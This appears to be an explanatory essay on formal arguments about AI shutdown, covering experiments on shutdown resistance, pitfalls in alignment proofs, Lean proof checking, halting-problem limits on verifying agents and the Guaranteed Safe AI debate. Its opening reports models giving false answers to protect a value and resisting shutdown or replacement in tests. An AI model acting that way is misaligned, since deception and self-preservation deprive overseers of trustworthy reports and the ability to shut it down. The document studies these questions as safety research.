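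Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17% of cases when it had the option to decline. It gave these false answers to protect a value, much as the realistic chess program rejects changes to its goal. But that value was refusing harmful requests, not Opus's own continued operation, and the model being trained might have been a different Claude. The researchers also chose cases that Claude models were likely to care about, so the result may not hold for other values.

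### The evidence for each premise

Language models also often acted to keep running in the tests by Cullen and colleagues and by Hudson, where continuing helped them achieve a goal they already had.

| Premise | Present evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can recognise and affect its shutdown | Supported for models with suitable tools |
| Its goals are stable | Contradicted for many goals given in a prompt; partly supported for grader approval and some trained values |
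| Shutdown is a loss because it interrupts a task | Supported in several tests, though clear instructions often outweigh it |
| Shutdown is a loss in itself | Weakly supported by some replacement tests; contradicted as a strong motive by the maths controls |
| It accepts a cost to avoid shutdown | Supported in constructed scenarios; failures to stop are uncommon in ordinary work when the model can verify the request |
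| It acts in advance to stop people from asking | Largely untested |

Today's models are therefore more like the coffee robot than an agent that values its own survival. They sometimes resist shutdown to finish a task, but this depends heavily on their instructions and how they interpret the situation. A model with a lasting goal learned in training would be closer to the agents in the proofs, but few shutdown experiments have tested whether models have such a goal.

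## What counts as evidence for a formal claim about alignment?

Experiments on language models can't show that a theorem follows from its premises, or that its definition of alignment is a good one. A reader of such a theorem has four separate questions to answer:

1. Is the proof valid?
2. Can anything satisfy its premises?
3. Do its formal terms mean what the words suggest?
4. Do real systems fit the model?

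### How each check can fail

An argument that safe neural networks are too rare for training ever to find one is invalid if it assumes that any drop in a network's safety margin makes the network unsafe. Suppose the margin varies smoothly with the network's settings, and a network counts as safe if its margin is at least 1. A small change to the settings of any safe network can lower its margin, but it doesn't follow that unsafe networks lie arbitrarily close to every safe one, or that safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible settings. A network with a margin of 3 might have a margin of 2.9 after a small change, and because the margin varies smoothly, all networks with close enough settings are also safe.

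A valid proof can also be vacuous, when no agent can meet its definition of alignment. Suppose an aligned agent must obey two principals, and one has ordered it to stay on while the other has ordered it to shut down. No agent can do both. The claim that every aligned agent gives up self-preservation is then true only because there are no aligned agents, and the claim that every aligned agent resists shutdown is true for the same reason.

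A definition can already contain the conclusion a proof is meant to establish. If a paper defines an aligned agent as one that never acts to keep itself running, the proof that no aligned agent preserves itself takes one line. Mao's definition of indifference has the opposite fault, since on one reading every agent meets it.

A mismatch between a term and its definition can be harder to spot. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an AI system cannot have all three of these qualities. They define an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and a human-level system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that fell short of people on one problem and outdid them on every other would not meet the second definition, although most people would call it human-level.

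Finally, the model may leave out something that matters. Suppose designers prove that a robot can't prevent its own shutdown, using a model in which none of its actions affects the button. But the real robot can park a trolley in front of the button. Krakovna and Kramar's premise that training picks at random among goals also needs to be checked against real training, because no proof can confirm it.

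### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would reject the argument about safety margins but accept the theorems about contradictory orders and about agents that never keep themselves running, because their proofs are valid.

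Some gaps in a Lean file are easy to find. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and authors can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, someone could add "every aligned agent accepts shutdown" as an axiom and then prove the same statement in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader would notice the added axiom.

Mistakes in definitions are harder to catch. Lean's main mathematical library defines division by 0 as 0. Suppose someone defines the value of running forever as r/(1 − γ), the usual formula for a reward of r per step, but forgets to require that γ is below 1. For a perfectly patient agent, with γ = 1, Lean evaluates r/0 as 0 and would accept a proof that this agent values running forever no more than being off.

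Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* describes a project that guards against such mistakes. People write the definitions and theorems in one file, along with small lemmas that serve as sanity checks. AI writes most of the proofs in another file, and a tool confirms that the two files match. A sanity check for the formula above might be that an agent places a higher value on running if it earns more per step. The attempt to prove this would fail at γ = 1 and expose the error.

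Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper about liability, combines checked and unchecked results. A company that sells AI services can promise that capable people will step in when the AI fails, and agree to pay a penalty if they don't. In Bauer's model, the size of the penalty courts will enforce depends on the size the market already expects. With figures chosen to fit England, an expected penalty below 1.77 times the client's loss falls to 1 times the loss, which is plain compensation, and one above 1.77 rises to 4. If insurers withdraw long enough to push the expected penalty below 1.77, it stays low even after they return.

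Bauer's Lean file contains 17 theorems, with no missing proofs and no axioms. They prove that self-confirming levels of expectation exist, and that expectations below such a level never rise past it unless the rules become more generous. They don't establish when a second stable level appears or how long a recovery by chance would take. Bauer proves those results on paper because they need real analysis, the mathematics of limits and continuous quantities, which Lean's core doesn't include. No proof could show that courts behave this way, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest on which the model depends.

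The method can handle the unchecked part, but nobody has done that work yet. *Clawristotle*, a project by AI agents and mathematicians, includes a complete Lean proof of a research-level theorem in analysis about electrically charged gases. If a paper says its Lean verification is in progress, readers should treat its proofs like any others on paper until they can run the finished file.

### Why no procedure can judge every agent

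In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no checker can always tell whether an agent altered by an adversary would ever disable its off switch. An attacker who can rewrite an agent's code can turn it into any program. So for any program P, the attacker can make an agent that runs P and disables the switch if and only if P stops. A checker that worked on every such agent could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve it.

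This rules out a single procedure that correctly judges every agent, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. It is easy to prove that the agent will disable its switch if P counts to ten, and that it never will if P repeats one step forever. If P searches for a counterexample to a hard conjecture, judging the agent is as hard as settling the conjecture, but designers don't have to build that agent. They can use a checker that approves an agent only when it finds a proof of safety, and refuse to run anything else. The checker would reject some safe agents but never approve an unsafe one, provided the model used in the proof was right.

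Nayebi also argues that checking becomes practical if the verifier looks only a limited number of steps ahead. But Nayebi counts an agent as safe only if its probability of misbehaving within those steps is exactly zero, and test runs alone can't establish that. An agent that misbehaves once in a million runs would pass 10,000 independent tests 99% of the time. Tests can support a looser standard if they resemble real use. In that case, 3,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the agent misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of runs.

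In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no method of certifying systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves can always be right, always give an answer and always be fast. The cautious checker may fail to approve some safe agents. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could in principle check any one finite system by searching all its states. That search may take far too long, as it would for chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. No single procedure can check all possible finite machines.

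The paper's Theorem 7 is about self-modification by a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The rule must make at least one safe program unsafe, and programs that never answer must count as unsafe before and after the change. Under these conditions, the paper correctly proves that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

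Gumbau Mezquita then infers that even when a program is known to be safe, no procedure can tell whether it will be safe after the next change. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example of a rule for changing programs shows. In that example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the changed program answers no input except possibly 0. A safe program therefore always becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every safe program. The difficulty is in telling whether the original program is safe, which the inference assumes is already known.

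The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor ignores its input and runs the old program on 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is 0. Even if we know that the old program answers every input, no procedure can always tell whether it ever answers 0.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But an agent could learn a new fact every day while its shutdown code stayed protected from every change. If safety means obeying the off switch, no permitted change makes this agent unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

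### The dispute over proof-based assurance

Developers rely mainly on tests to judge whether an AI system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can't give enough confidence in highly capable systems. Evaluators studied ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

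Their alternative has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the hospital's ventilator, the specification might require the machine to stop within a second whenever a nurse turns an authorised key. The world model would cover the key, the wiring and the software.

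Critics object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model lets people inspect them.

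In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that models good enough for the threats that matter most will exist soon. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check that bugs wouldn't crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

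Living things are much harder to model than landers. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A person who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't check which program is answering. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

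Some readers thought Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one in the proposal. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't depend on a 0% failure rate, since the specification can allow for some probability of harm. Another commenter pointed out that building a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body.

The argument continued under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach. A critic asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model broad enough to include everything people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested modelling each person as having a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set.

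A proof about shutdown doesn't always need assumptions about how people behave. For example, a proof that an AI-controlled ventilator stops when the nurse turns the key can allow the nurse to do anything. Proving that the ventilator never talks the nurse out of turning the key does require a theory of how people respond to persuasion, because a nurse who might do anything might be persuaded by any remark. No existing theory is precise enough, so proof-based assurance is most promising for the shutdown mechanism itself. Dalrymple and colleagues include AI hardware with a remote kill switch among the tasks that don't require complex models or specifications.

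### Testing one premise at a time

A reader can test a new proof of conflict by changing one premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, part of Nayebi's proof about the five button requirements assumes that being off is worth 0, so the agent resists shutdown whenever staying on is worth more than 0.

The argument still works if designers can give shutdown any fixed value s, instead of 0. Suppose that carrying on is worth 4 to the ventilator on a quiet ward and 7 on a busy one. If s is below 7, the ventilator has a reason to resist shutdown on the busy ward. If s is above 4, it has a reason to cause its own shutdown on the quiet ward. Every number is below 7 or above 4, so the ventilator has at least one of these reasons whatever value the designers choose.

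If we drop the premise altogether, the value of shutdown can depend on the situation, as it does with the compensating term of Soares and colleagues. When shutdown is worth 4 on the quiet ward and 7 on the busy one, the ventilator no longer has a reason to prevent or cause it on either. This part of the proof therefore depends on shutdown having the same value everywhere, whatever that value is.
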